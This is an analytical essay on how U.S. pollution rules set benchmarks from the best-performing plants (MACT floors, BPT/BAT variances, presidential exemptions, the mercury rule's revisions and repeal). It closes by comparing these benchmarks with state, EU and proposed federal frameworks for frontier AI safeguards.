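The 2022 rule also led to the dispute over whether U.S. Sugar's $65 million boiler, which opened in 2019, still counted as new. The boiler burns bagasse, the pulp left after juicing sugarcane, and it replaced three older boilers that polluted more. It already emitted less than the revised limits for existing boilers allowed.

The case depended on the meaning of "first proposes" in the statute's definition of a new source. EPA thought the words meant the first standard for that kind of boiler, while the company thought they meant the first proposal of each successive standard. Both sides admitted the other's reading was possible. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit chose the company's reading because it fit the rest of the statute better.

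New sources generally have to comply at once, but U.S. Sugar could not have planned for standards that EPA proposed after the boiler was finished. EPA recognized this and offered these "new" boilers three years to comply, but Congress had given that option to existing sources. The court also noted that EPA must review its standards every eight years. Under the agency's reading, a boiler built in 2011 would have to match the best boiler of 2034. And if the first proposal permanently determined which boilers count as new, EPA should have set the cutoff at 2003, when it first proposed boiler standards, not 2010.

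EPA's reading would also have given companies a reason to keep old equipment. Because U.S. Sugar had replaced three dirty boilers, it would have had to match the best boiler in the country, while a competitor that kept its old boilers would have had to meet only the average-based standard. Under the court's reading, a new plant still has to meet the strict limit that applied when it was built. But when EPA next tightens the standards, the plant counts as existing and can comply with the easier, average-based standard.

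### Research facilities and small sources

Congress required a separate category for research and laboratory facilities "as necessary to assure the equitable treatment of such facilities." To qualify, a facility must exist mainly to develop new processes and products, operate under the close supervision of technically trained staff, and make no products for commercial sale except in trivial amounts. Because of the separate category, EPA compares a laboratory with other laboratories instead of with a factory that uses the same chemicals, but the U.S. Code does not exempt these facilities from standards.

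Small sources can be put in a separate group, and they can also get a more lenient standard. For "area sources", which emit too little to count as major sources, EPA may require "generally available" controls or management practices instead of a MACT standard. EPA then has no duty to check the residual risk later.

Congress required EPA to regulate enough area sources to cover 90 percent of their emissions of the 30 pollutants that most threatened health in cities. EPA must also justify the milder standard if someone challenges it. According to Justia's summary of the earlier boiler ruling, *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), the court told EPA to explain why it had chosen generally available controls over MACT for small boilers' emissions of metals other than mercury.

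A threshold in tons is a crude guide to danger, because some pollutants are harmful in small amounts. EPA researchers found that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, is 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, New York Times, 2026) reports that one sterilizing plant near Richmond, Virginia, has a permit to release up to 400 pounds of it a year, which is 2 percent of the 10 tons a year that would make the plant a major source. EPA can lower the threshold for a potent pollutant, but this does not happen automatically.

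### Unusual plants and plants that cannot pay

Even a carefully chosen group may include a plant that EPA did not anticipate. The Clean Water Act does not expressly provide for variances from BPT, but EPA's rules allow one if a plant's equipment, process or other relevant circumstances are "fundamentally different" from those EPA considered when it set the limit. In 1977 EPA included such a provision in its rules for coal mines and for producers of crushed stone, sand and gravel. It refused to treat a company's inability to afford compliance as sufficient grounds for a variance.

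The Fourth Circuit found this too restrictive, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with EPA in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980). Justice White reasoned that EPA had already compared costs with benefits when it set the BPT limit. A plant whose circumstances make compliance unusually expensive can seek a variance, even if its owner is rich, because EPA's comparison didn't account for those circumstances. But if a plant faces the ordinary cost, the comparison is still correct, and its owner's lack of money is not grounds for a variance.

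White also thought that an exception for poor companies would defeat the purpose of BPT. To reduce pollution, the standard has to make the industry's worst performers improve or close, and these may be the plants least able to pay. Congress knew this when it passed the 1972 law, because a government report had predicted 200 to 300 plant closings from the first set of limits. It responded by offering small businesses cheap loans and letting EPA investigate companies' claims that pollution rules were forcing them to close.

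The variance from the stricter BAT standard takes an owner's finances into account, while the BPT variance does not. The Fourth Circuit had thought it illogical for the BPT variance to be less generous. White answered that a plant seeking relief from BAT must already meet BPT, which limits how much pollution the exception can allow. There would be no such limit if owners could be excused from BPT because they couldn't afford to comply.

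### Presidential exemptions

The Clean Air Act allows a broader exemption. Under paragraph (i)(4), the president may exempt any source from a hazardous air pollutant standard for up to two years if he determines that the technology to implement the standard "is not available" and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. He can renew it any number of times, for up to two years each time, and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress.

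No president had used this power before 2025. In March of that year, EPA invited companies to request exemptions by email. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026) describes how President Trump applied the power across six industries. Its author is a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which is suing over the exemptions.

| First proclamation | Industry | Extent of the exemption |
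|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coal-fired power plants | 68 plants, about a third of the industry, and later 71 |
| July 2025 | Chemical manufacturing | 50 plants, and later 70 |
| July 2025 | Commercial sterilizers | Nearly 45 percent of the industry |
| July 2025 | Taconite (iron ore) processing | The whole industry |
| October 2025 | Copper smelting | One of the two operating smelters |
| November 2025 | Coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills | The whole industry |

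*Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) counted more than 180 exempt facilities in May. By October 2026, Lipton and Joselow reported 202, in 39 states and Puerto Rico.

The evidence that controls were unavailable is weak. According to NRDC, EPA's own data showed that most of the power plant industry, including most of the exempt plants, had already installed the necessary technology. NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* (2025) explains that many of the new requirements for the chemical industry were work practices, such as more frequent leak checks. EPA concluded in October 2025 that coke plants would have no significant immediate difficulty complying, but six weeks later the president determined that the technology was unavailable. NRDC has an interest in the outcome, but Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than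 10,000 pages of government documents and also found that the equipment was readily accessible. They found little detail to support the industry's national security claims.

The administration's reasoning depends partly on a narrower definition of availability. The coke oven proclamation, quoted in a complaint published by the environmental law group Earthjustice (2025), refers to technology in a "commercially viable form" that would allow plants to comply by the deadline. Under that definition, a control could already operate at some plants without being available to the industry in time. This does not explain the exemptions for plants that could already comply.

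The courts may never decide whether the determinations were correct. Justice Department lawyers argue in *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in May in the chemical plant case, that the Clean Air Act bars the court from reviewing the exemption, that the court cannot order relief against the president, and that the challengers have no valid claim that he exceeded his powers. The challengers reply that if nobody can review the determination, the two conditions Congress set have no force. Challengers in the power plant case also argue that the president may exempt only individual plants that lack available technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*.

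As of August 2026, environmental and community groups had brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington, and the government was still arguing that judges could not review the exemptions. The power plant case has been on hold since September 2025. In February 2026 EPA repealed the 2024 standards that the plants were exempt from and restored the 2012 standards. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the case will stay on hold until the courts have dealt with challenges to that repeal.

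### Uniform rules and case-by-case limits

Variances and exemptions excuse plants from a national rule. For widespread pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and soot, American law often has officials set limits plant by plant from the start, using a benchmark that depends on the plant's location. Morag-Levine calls these limits "tailored" standards, as opposed to the uniform MACT standards for hazardous pollutants.

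In areas that don't meet national air quality standards, a large new or modified plant must achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate," which is the lowest rate that any state's plan requires of that type of plant or that any such plant achieves in practice. Owners can seek relief by showing that the limit is not achievable. In cleaner areas, the plant needs only the "best available control technology." State officials set this limit for each plant, taking into account cost, energy use and environmental effects, and it must be at least as strict as any national standard for new plants of that kind.

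The strictness of these case-by-case decisions depended on who had to justify them. Until 1987, a company proposed its own technology, and officials who wanted something better had to show why. The resulting limits were usually at or near the national minimum. EPA then reversed the procedure. Officials started with the most effective technology available, and a company that wanted to use something else had to explain why that technology was unsuitable or too expensive at its site.

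The European Union has also tried both approaches. Under a 1996 directive, national authorities set permits based on the best available techniques, but could consider a plant's location and local environment. An office in Seville published guidance on the best techniques for each industry, but authorities could disregard it. In 2004 the European Parliament complained of "remarkable variations" in how countries applied the directive. The Union made the conclusions in the guidance mandatory in 2010. Existing plants now have to meet the same limits as new ones, though they get more time. Authorities can still grant an exception if a plant's location or technical characteristics make the costs disproportionate to the benefits, and in 2024 the Union clarified the criteria.

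Morag-Levine traces the difference partly to legal tradition. English and American courts treated pollution as a local nuisance whose harm somebody had to prove, while France and Germany developed permit systems that required controls everywhere. She doesn't argue that either approach is better. American critics such as Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in the 1980s that uniform standards wasted billions of dollars a year by ignoring differences in plants' costs and in the damage their pollution caused.

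A uniform rule does make some plants pay for reductions that do little good, as those critics said. But the European directive and the early American permits suggest that officials who can adjust a standard for each plant will often apply it unevenly, or settle for the minimum, unless the company has to justify any departure from the standard.

Case-by-case limits are useful when no national standard exists yet. If EPA misses its deadline for a category of hazardous air polluters, permit officials must set each major plant a limit equivalent to the one EPA would have set. Companies that want to build a plant before there is a standard face a similar review. The officials must apply EPA's benchmark, so they still need to find out how well the best plants perform, probably with less data than a national survey would provide.

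## Whether the standard rises as the leaders improve

A standard based on the best plants does not automatically tighten as those plants improve. EPA may have no duty to recalculate it, and a company may have little reason to beat a limit it already meets. Pollution can fall for unrelated reasons, such as plants closing, so cleaner air or water does not prove that the standards have kept up.

### Old limits for water

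The U.S. Code requires EPA to revise its guidelines for water pollution limits at least once a year, but only "if appropriate." EPA must also review the limits themselves at least every five years. Neither duty requires EPA to tighten a limit whenever the best plants improve.

The Environmental Integrity Project's *How EPA is Failing Its Obligations Under the Clean Water Act* (2024), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, reports that almost two-thirds of the industries covered had limits between 30 and 50 years old. EPA had last revised its limits for dairies in 1975 and for oil refineries in 1985, and had never revised its 1974 limits for rubber manufacturing.

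An old limit may still be adequate if treatment in that industry has not improved, but EPA has to check. GAO's *Water Pollution*, a 2012 audit by Congress's investigative agency, examined how EPA screened industries between 2003 and 2010 for limits that might need revision. It recommended that the initial screening take better account of hazards and of advances in treatment technology. EPA agreed in principle with two of the audit's recommendations but said it lacked the resources for another.

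Courts can make EPA review its limits more carefully. In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. USEPA* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled with one judge dissenting on EPA's refusal to revise the limits for seven industries. According to LexBlog, the court agreed that EPA need not revise a limit merely because it is outdated, but said the agency must check that the limit still satisfies the Act. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, reports that the judges found EPA had paid too little attention to current control technologies. They singled out its explanation for keeping the 1984 limits on plastics molding and forming. The court told EPA to reconsider or explain its decision better, so EPA could still leave the limits as they are.

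EPA can also start a revision and abandon it. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Despite Legal Requirement for Annual Reviews, 66% of EPA Standards for Industry* cited meat-processing discharges more than two-thirds below the industry average as evidence that other plants could improve. EPA proposed stricter limits for meat and poultry plants in January 2024, including phosphorus limits for 126 plants, but later withdrew the proposal. Eight environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groups Challenge EPA Refusal to Limit Slaughterhouse Pollution* (2025).

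### The eight-year review for air

For hazardous air pollutants, EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary," taking into account developments in practices, processes and control technologies. EPA may consider cost in this technology review, which is separate from the residual risk review. It does not have to recalculate the MACT floor. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) cites D.C. Circuit decisions from 2008 and 2013 on that point.

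The floor therefore reflects how the best plants performed when EPA calculated it. In the example of 100 brick kilns, the 12 cleanest averaged 6 grams of pollutant per ton of product. If they later cut their average to 3 grams, the limit would stay at 6 until EPA decided a revision was necessary.

Automatic recalculation would cause a different problem. Suppose every kiln above 6 grams cuts its emissions to exactly 6 to comply. Six of the 12 cleanest kilns now emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams, and the other six emit 6 grams each, so the average is 4.5. The new floor would be a quarter lower even though the cleanest kilns had not improved. If the kilns complied each time and EPA kept recalculating, the floor would keep falling.

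| Calculation | Floor (grams per ton, before any allowance for variation) |
|---|---|
| First | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.5 |
| Third | 3.75 |
| Fourth | 3.3 |

The floor would eventually approach 2 grams, the level of the cleanest kilns, and EPA could not cite cost as a reason to stop it. An average-of-the-best standard would slowly turn into a best-performer standard. A standard based on the single best kiln would stay at 2 grams until some kiln did better.

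### Why a court accepted old data

Even when EPA recalculates a floor, it may not have to use its newest data. After the D.C. Circuit found errors in 34 boiler standards, EPA replaced them in 2022 using the data behind its 2013 standards. It had newer data, which would have made some of the limits stricter. Environmental groups argued that EPA had to use all the information it had when it issued the rule, because the statute refers to sources "for which the Administrator has emissions information."

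In 2024 the D.C. Circuit replied that under the groups' reading, EPA might never finish a rule. A test result that arrived the day before a rule came out would force EPA to start again, and another might arrive before it finished the next version. EPA would also have to use data it knew to be unreliable.

The judges found EPA's reasons sensible. They had told the agency to correct a mistake, not to write standards from scratch, and the 168 standards that remained valid came from the same data. If EPA had used newer data for only the other 34, some owners would have faced stricter limits than others just because EPA had made an error in their standards.

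The court also said that reusing the data helped EPA act promptly, but this reason is less convincing because the agency took nearly six years. The judges left open whether the statute restricts EPA's choice of data in other ways. They noted that EPA had consulted the newer data when it set beyond-the-floor standards, which kept several groups of boilers at their 2013 limits.

### The power plant mercury rule, from 2012 to 2024

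EPA's rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants has gone through two technology reviews with opposite results, followed by a repeal. EPA issued the original limits in 2012, using soot as a stand-in for arsenic, lead, nickel and similar metals because these mostly leave the smokestack in the soot. Plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, received a looser mercury limit than other coal plants.

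In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding whether to regulate power plants under this program. The limits stayed in force while the agency reconsidered. In 2020 EPA completed its first eight-year review and left the limits unchanged because it judged the residual risk acceptable and found no cost-effective advances in technology.

After a change of president, EPA reviewed the rule again. In May 2024 it still considered the risk acceptable, but it tightened the limits because it now thought better controls were available at a reasonable cost. The changes lasted less than two years.

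| Requirement for existing plants | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot from coal plants (pounds per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel) | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Mercury from lignite plants (pounds per trillion British thermal units) | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| How plants measure soot | Choice of methods, including quarterly tests | Continuous monitors only | Choice of methods |

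By 2024 most of the industry emitted far less soot than the 2012 limit allowed. Among the 296 coal-burning units that EPA assessed, the median unit emitted 0.004 pounds. The best 12 percent would have averaged no more than that, so a recalculated floor would probably have been stricter than 0.010 pounds unless EPA added a large allowance for variation.

EPA instead chose a limit that 93 percent of the industry already met, according to comments described in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran 2026). The agency wanted the remaining plants, many with outdated or poorly performing controls, to catch up. It estimated the cost at $10.5 million per ton of toxic metals removed. EPA justified this unusually high cost by pointing to the power industry's size and revenue and to the small number of plants that would have to pay.

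### The repeal and the meaning of "necessary"

In February 2026 EPA repealed all three changes. It gave two reasons for restoring the old soot limit and said either would be enough.

The first was cost. EPA now expected fewer coal plants to retire, partly because the technology sector's demand for electricity was growing. It estimated that 37 units would have to improve their controls, at a cost of $93.7 million a year, or about $2.5 million each. They would emit 2,567 fewer tons of soot a year, but only 8.4 fewer tons of toxic metals, which works out at $11.1 million per ton of metal. EPA said this was almost ten times the highest cost per ton it had accepted for such metals in earlier technology reviews.

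EPA's second reason was a new reading of "necessary." EPA now says that when a standard has already brought the cancer risk below one in a million, further controls are generally necessary only if they cost little compared with controls it has accepted before. The new reading applies from the second technology review onward, because EPA conducts the first alongside the residual risk review. In 2020, EPA had estimated that toxic metals other than mercury from any one coal plant added at most 0.3 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

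EPA argues that "necessary" is a broad word. The review provision does not mention cost either, yet the courts have let the agency consider it. In its 2015 decision on power plants, the Supreme Court also approved of EPA considering health risks when deciding whether regulation was "necessary" under a neighboring provision.

Opponents reply that the provision requires EPA to consider developments in technology, and that Congress put risk in a separate review with its own tests. Hart-Curran notes that earlier administrations, including President Trump's first, did not merge the two reviews. EPA called them independent in 2024.

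The opponents' argument fits the design of the 1990 law better, because Congress did not require a finding about safety before EPA could require proven controls. Under EPA's new reading, a finding of low risk can block those controls. Technology reviews would continue under this reading. EPA says it would still require inexpensive improvements, and would apply its usual cost test if other risks to health remained too high.

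EPA gave a different reason for relaxing the mercury limit on lignite plants. The mercury content of lignite varies widely, and the agency said the 2024 limit relied on too little data, from two unrepresentative facilities. That concern is reasonable, but EPA had also used only two units to calculate its original floor for plants burning low-grade coal near the mine.

The agency dropped the requirement for continuous soot monitors because other methods were cheaper and plants were already emitting less than their limits allowed. It will have less evidence of plants' everyday performance if it revises the standard again.

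EPA estimated that the repeal would save companies $670 million between 2028 and 2037. It also predicted that the repeal would raise power plants' mercury emissions by 23 percent in 2030 and 2035, but it put no dollar value on the extra pollution. In 2024, EPA had valued some of the stricter rule's health and climate benefits at $390 million, about half of the rule's $790 million cost. The $390 million left out the benefits of cutting mercury and other toxic metals, so neither analysis shows whether the stricter limits were worth their cost.

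### The challenge in court

About two dozen health and environmental groups sued the EPA on March 30 (Borst, *EPA faces lawsuit over power plant rollback*, 2026). Massachusetts, 16 other states, the District of Columbia, Chicago, New York City and Harris County, Texas, filed their own petition. The D.C. Circuit combined the cases on April 1.

The challengers may have a good argument that EPA should have considered intermediate limits. An agency that repeals a policy must consider less drastic options within it, but EPA did not analyze any soot limit between 0.010 and 0.030. With so many units already below 0.010, a limit of 0.015 or 0.020 might have required only the worst performers to improve.

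In April, public interest groups also asked EPA to reconsider the repeal. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the groups then requested a six-month pause in the lawsuit so that EPA could respond. EPA and industry groups opposed the pause on May 28, when the case was still pending.

### Why a leader might hide an improvement

A company that finds a better control may have a reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose an owner with eleven kilns installs an experimental filter on one. If the filter works and EPA counts that kiln among the best, the stricter floor will apply to the other ten. The owner might therefore postpone the experiment until EPA has finished the rule. Similarly, Kohler restarted an idle scrubber to give EPA data, and EPA then included the kiln in the benchmark.

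The same rule can help an owner whose kilns are all clean, because a stricter floor costs that owner little and forces competitors to spend money. Specialist suppliers of filters and scrubbers also profit, since every kiln that has to catch up is a potential customer, so they have the most reason to advertise an improvement. A company with a mix of clean and dirty plants has the most reason to hide one.

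Power companies' behavior supports part of this account. In 2018 their trade groups and several unions asked EPA to leave the 2012 mercury rule in place, saying that all the covered plants had complied. A similar letter in 2019 warned that weakening the rule could make it harder for companies to recover the money they had spent. So companies may defend a standard once they have paid to meet it, but still oppose a stricter one. When EPA tightened the rule in 2024, electric cooperatives and mining groups were among those who fought the change.

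EPA's limited duty to update weakens both incentives. A company has less to fear from an improvement made after EPA has set the floor, because the agency does not have to count it. For the same reason, a clean company or an equipment maker cannot be confident that the improvement will force others to catch up.

Companies also have more ordinary reasons to beat a limit. Under the restored power plant rule, a unit that stays below half the soot limit for three years can test its emissions less often. A margin of safety protects a company from fines when something goes wrong. *Enforcement and Over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that pulp and paper mills already within their limits cut their discharges further when regulators fined other mills. Such caution may explain some of the low soot readings in 2024.

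### Leaving out the newest leaders

The Clean Air Act lets some companies improve without immediately raising the standard for everyone. When EPA calculates the floor for existing sources, it excludes those that first reached the "lowest achievable emission rate" within 18 months before EPA proposes the new standard or 30 months before EPA issues it, whichever date is later. That rate is the strict standard for large new plants in areas with poor air quality.

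If EPA proposed a standard in January 2030 and issued it in January 2032, the two cutoff dates would be July 2028 and July 2029, and the later one would apply. EPA would count a kiln that first reached the strict rate in March 2029 and exclude one that first reached it in September 2029.

Suppose the owner of a dirty kiln cuts its emissions to 1 gram per ton, low enough to meet the strict rate. If EPA counted that kiln, it would replace the 14-gram kiln in the top 12, and the floor would fall from 6 grams to 4.9. Because EPA excludes it, the floor stays at 6, and the owner can install the new control without tightening the floor for its other kilns.

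The protection is incomplete, and it favors large improvements over modest ones. If an owner makes a smaller cut that misses the strict rate, the kiln is not excluded and can still tighten the floor. The exclusion also does not apply to the floor for new plants or to categories with fewer than 30 sources, where each source in the benchmark has more influence. EPA can still use an excluded plant as evidence for a beyond-the-floor standard.

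The exclusion delays when other plants must match the newest control. The delay may become permanent, because EPA does not have to recalculate the floor once the excluded plant is no longer new to the strict rate. The rule therefore reduces the penalty for adopting a control first, but it also reduces the commercial reward for the equipment maker that supplied it.

### The 1985 debate over technology standards

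Ackerman and Stewart made the best-known case against technology standards in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985). They argued that BAT rules could get companies to install established controls but gave them little incentive to invent better ones, and might even discourage them from trying. Strict rules for new plants also penalized companies that replaced old equipment. Regulators spent their time arguing with each industry about engineering and then defending the results in court.

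They proposed that companies buy and sell permits to pollute. A company that polluted less than its permits allowed could sell the spare ones, so each additional ton it cut would be worth money. The government would set the total amount of pollution and would no longer need to identify the best technology for each industry.

Ackerman and Stewart were responding to Latin's *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985), which had defended uniform standards earlier that year in the same journal. Latin objected that critics were comparing existing standards with idealized alternatives, when regulators rarely knew enough about costs and harms to design an efficient system. He argued that uniform standards needed less information, were more predictable and easier for the public to follow, and were more likely to survive in court. He added that they gave companies fewer opportunities to obstruct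 regulation and agencies fewer opportunities to bend to political pressure.

Latin's case is especially strong for hazardous pollutants, because a ton of arsenic and a ton of nickel do different damage, and a trade could move pollution from one neighborhood to another. But the practical advantages he listed give a company no reason to do better than the standard. His argument justifies accepting weaker incentives in return for rules that regulators can write and enforce.

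### What patents show

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) uses patents, expert interviews and other evidence to trace the development of scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from power plant exhaust. Scrubber patents were rare before 1970 and increased sharply as the government began to require pollution controls. This supports the view that regulation creates a market for equipment makers.

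Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, linked patents to the operating costs and performance of scrubbers at individual power plants. Before 1990, rules for new coal plants effectively required scrubbers that removed up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The patented inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run, and Popp estimated that a typical patent saved the industry about $6 million. But the inventions did little to increase the share of pollution that scrubbers removed.

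That changed after Congress created the market in sulfur dioxide allowances in 1990. A company could now profit by removing more than 90 percent, and new inventions began to remove more sulfur dioxide as well as cut costs. Ackerman and Stewart were right that a fixed standard gives inventors little reason to exceed it. But if they meant that technology standards produce little innovation of any kind, they were wrong, because there were more scrubber patents before trading began than after.

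Both studies compare a requirement with no requirement, or a fixed standard with a market. Neither tests whether inventors respond differently to a standard based on the average of the best plants than to one based on the single best plant. Popp's result does suggest that the frequency of updates to a benchmark matters, because a supplier who expects the standard to rise has more reason to develop a control that beats the current one.

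### What happened to pollution

Keiser and Shapiro (2019), in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, used 50 million measurements from 240,000 sites to find that the share of US waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. To look for a cause, they compared rivers upstream and downstream of city sewage plants before and after the plants received federal grants. The grants reduced pollution, at a cost of about $1.5 million a year for each mile of river made safe for fishing.

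This is good evidence about the grants but weak evidence about BPT and BAT, because the comparison did not isolate the effect of industrial limits. Some kinds of water pollution were already falling before 1972. The Environmental Integrity Project reports that 51 percent of the river and stream miles that states have assessed are too polluted for uses such as fishing or swimming, but this does not prove that the industrial limits failed. Farm runoff is a major cause, and technology-based limits mostly do not cover it. States have also not assessed 73 percent of river and stream miles.

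Some before-and-after comparisons of MACT standards show large drops in emissions. EPA estimated that power plants emitted 86 percent less mercury in 2017 than in 2010, before the mercury rule. Coal generation fell by about 35 percent over the same period, but mercury emissions per unit of coal power fell by almost 80 percent, which suggests that controls made a big difference. State mercury rules and other federal air rules probably contributed, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from MACT.

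*Do EPA Regulations Affect Labor Demand?* (Gray, Shadbegian and colleagues, 2014) used a comparison group to study the paper industry, but it measured jobs rather than pollution. It examined a set of rules that combined MACT standards for air with BAT limits for water. Using census data on individual plants from 1992 to 2007, it found that employment fell by about 3 to 7 percent at some of the plants the rules covered, although not every estimate was statistically significant. Because some plants faced both kinds of standard, we can't determine from this result which benchmark was more costly.

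Researchers could test the choice of benchmark more directly by comparing otherwise similar industries on either side of the Clean Air Act's 30-source threshold. But the floor is based on five sources just below the threshold and about four just above it, probably too small a difference to have a clear effect on pollution. Comparing new and existing plants would test a larger difference in the benchmark, but new plants also have newer equipment, which could make them cleaner under either standard.

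## What AI safeguard rules use as their benchmark today

None of the main AI safeguard rules or proposals ranks frontier developers and calculates a standard from the best of them. Several let each developer write its own safety policy and require the developer to follow it. Others refer to "best practices," to the "state of the art" or to a level of risk that somebody has to judge. In the United States, negligence law also applies, even where legislators have passed no AI law.

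### What negligence law asks

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result. What other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit. Two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed the storm warnings, and most tug owners did not supply radios. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a radio was cheap and reliable and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. (The claim was technically about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts cite it in negligence cases.)

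The decision did not make the best performer the standard either. One tug line had supplied radios, but Hand relied on how little they cost and how much danger they could prevent. In a 1947 case he put this as a formula: a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. A judge or jury decides whether the company should have taken the precaution, usually after someone has been hurt.

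*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) applies these rules to AI and concludes that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards against misuse, may substantially increase their exposure to lawsuits. Falling behind rivals is therefore risky for a developer, but matching them is not a complete defense if all of them are careless. Medicine is the main exception, because courts usually judge doctors by the custom of their profession. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the industry's habits could become the legal standard, but courts have mostly refused to treat software developers as professionals in that sense.

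### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, and incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

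The law does not specify which practices count as best, or require a developer's safeguards to be as good as anyone else's. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This is like letting a brick maker choose its own emissions limit and fining it only if it exceeds that limit.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was close to the negligence standard but would have applied before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

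Something similar has happened in other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies can comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The part on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, was written on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

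The Code defines "best practice" as what those companies accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." Best practice therefore depends on agreement within the industry, while the state of the art could be set by one leading developer, or by a research group that sells no models. Similarly, EPA may base BAT on a single plant or a pilot study.

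The Code applies the higher standard mainly to how companies assess risk. Their safety frameworks, model evaluations and methods of estimating risk must be at least state of the art. Safeguards must be "appropriate," which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer. An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

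Safeguards must also withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them and keep the remaining risk "acceptable." Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, includes a safety margin and justifies the result to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. This standard is closer to the Clean Air Act's old "ample margin of safety" than to a comparison between plants, except that the company proposes the margin.

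Because the Code refers to the best methods at any given time, its standard can rise without a new rule, whereas a MACT floor stays fixed until EPA revises it. Companies have to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. The disadvantage is uncertainty, since companies cannot look up a number that represents the state of the art. A company must record why it chose a method and show the record to the AI Office on request.

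The effort required depends on the size of the risk rather than on what a company can afford, although small companies may get simpler requirements. A developer can use a cheaper method if it shows that the method is at least as safe.

The Code is more concrete about the security of model weights. The attackers that companies must protect against include a group equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code lists measures such as encryption and background checks, and a company may substitute others that achieve the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it also means that when one company publishes its weights, another may no longer have to protect its own.

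#### Similarly safe models

The Code also compares models, but for a different purpose than EPA compares plants. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. The developer must also have no reason to think that differences in safeguards or behavior make the new model materially more dangerous.

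The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights and safeguards. It will usually have to choose one of its own models, since rivals rarely share that much. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

A reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment. But a model already on the market before the Code came out can qualify without one, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. An old model that nobody examined closely could therefore serve as the comparison for a new one. The comparison helps developers avoid repeating tests on nearly identical models, but it can't improve anyone's safeguards.

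### Two blueprints for federal law

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require "appropriate safeguards" suited to how a company makes its model available. It would turn the common elements of the state laws into a federal law and override the states. Khan points out that the blueprint's annual audits would test whether a company follows its own framework, so they would not reveal whether the framework is any good.

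The blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger version, under which the government could stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Neither company's proposal uses rivals' safeguards as the standard for judging whether a company's own are adequate.

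Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that existing state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Its August paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. The standards would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

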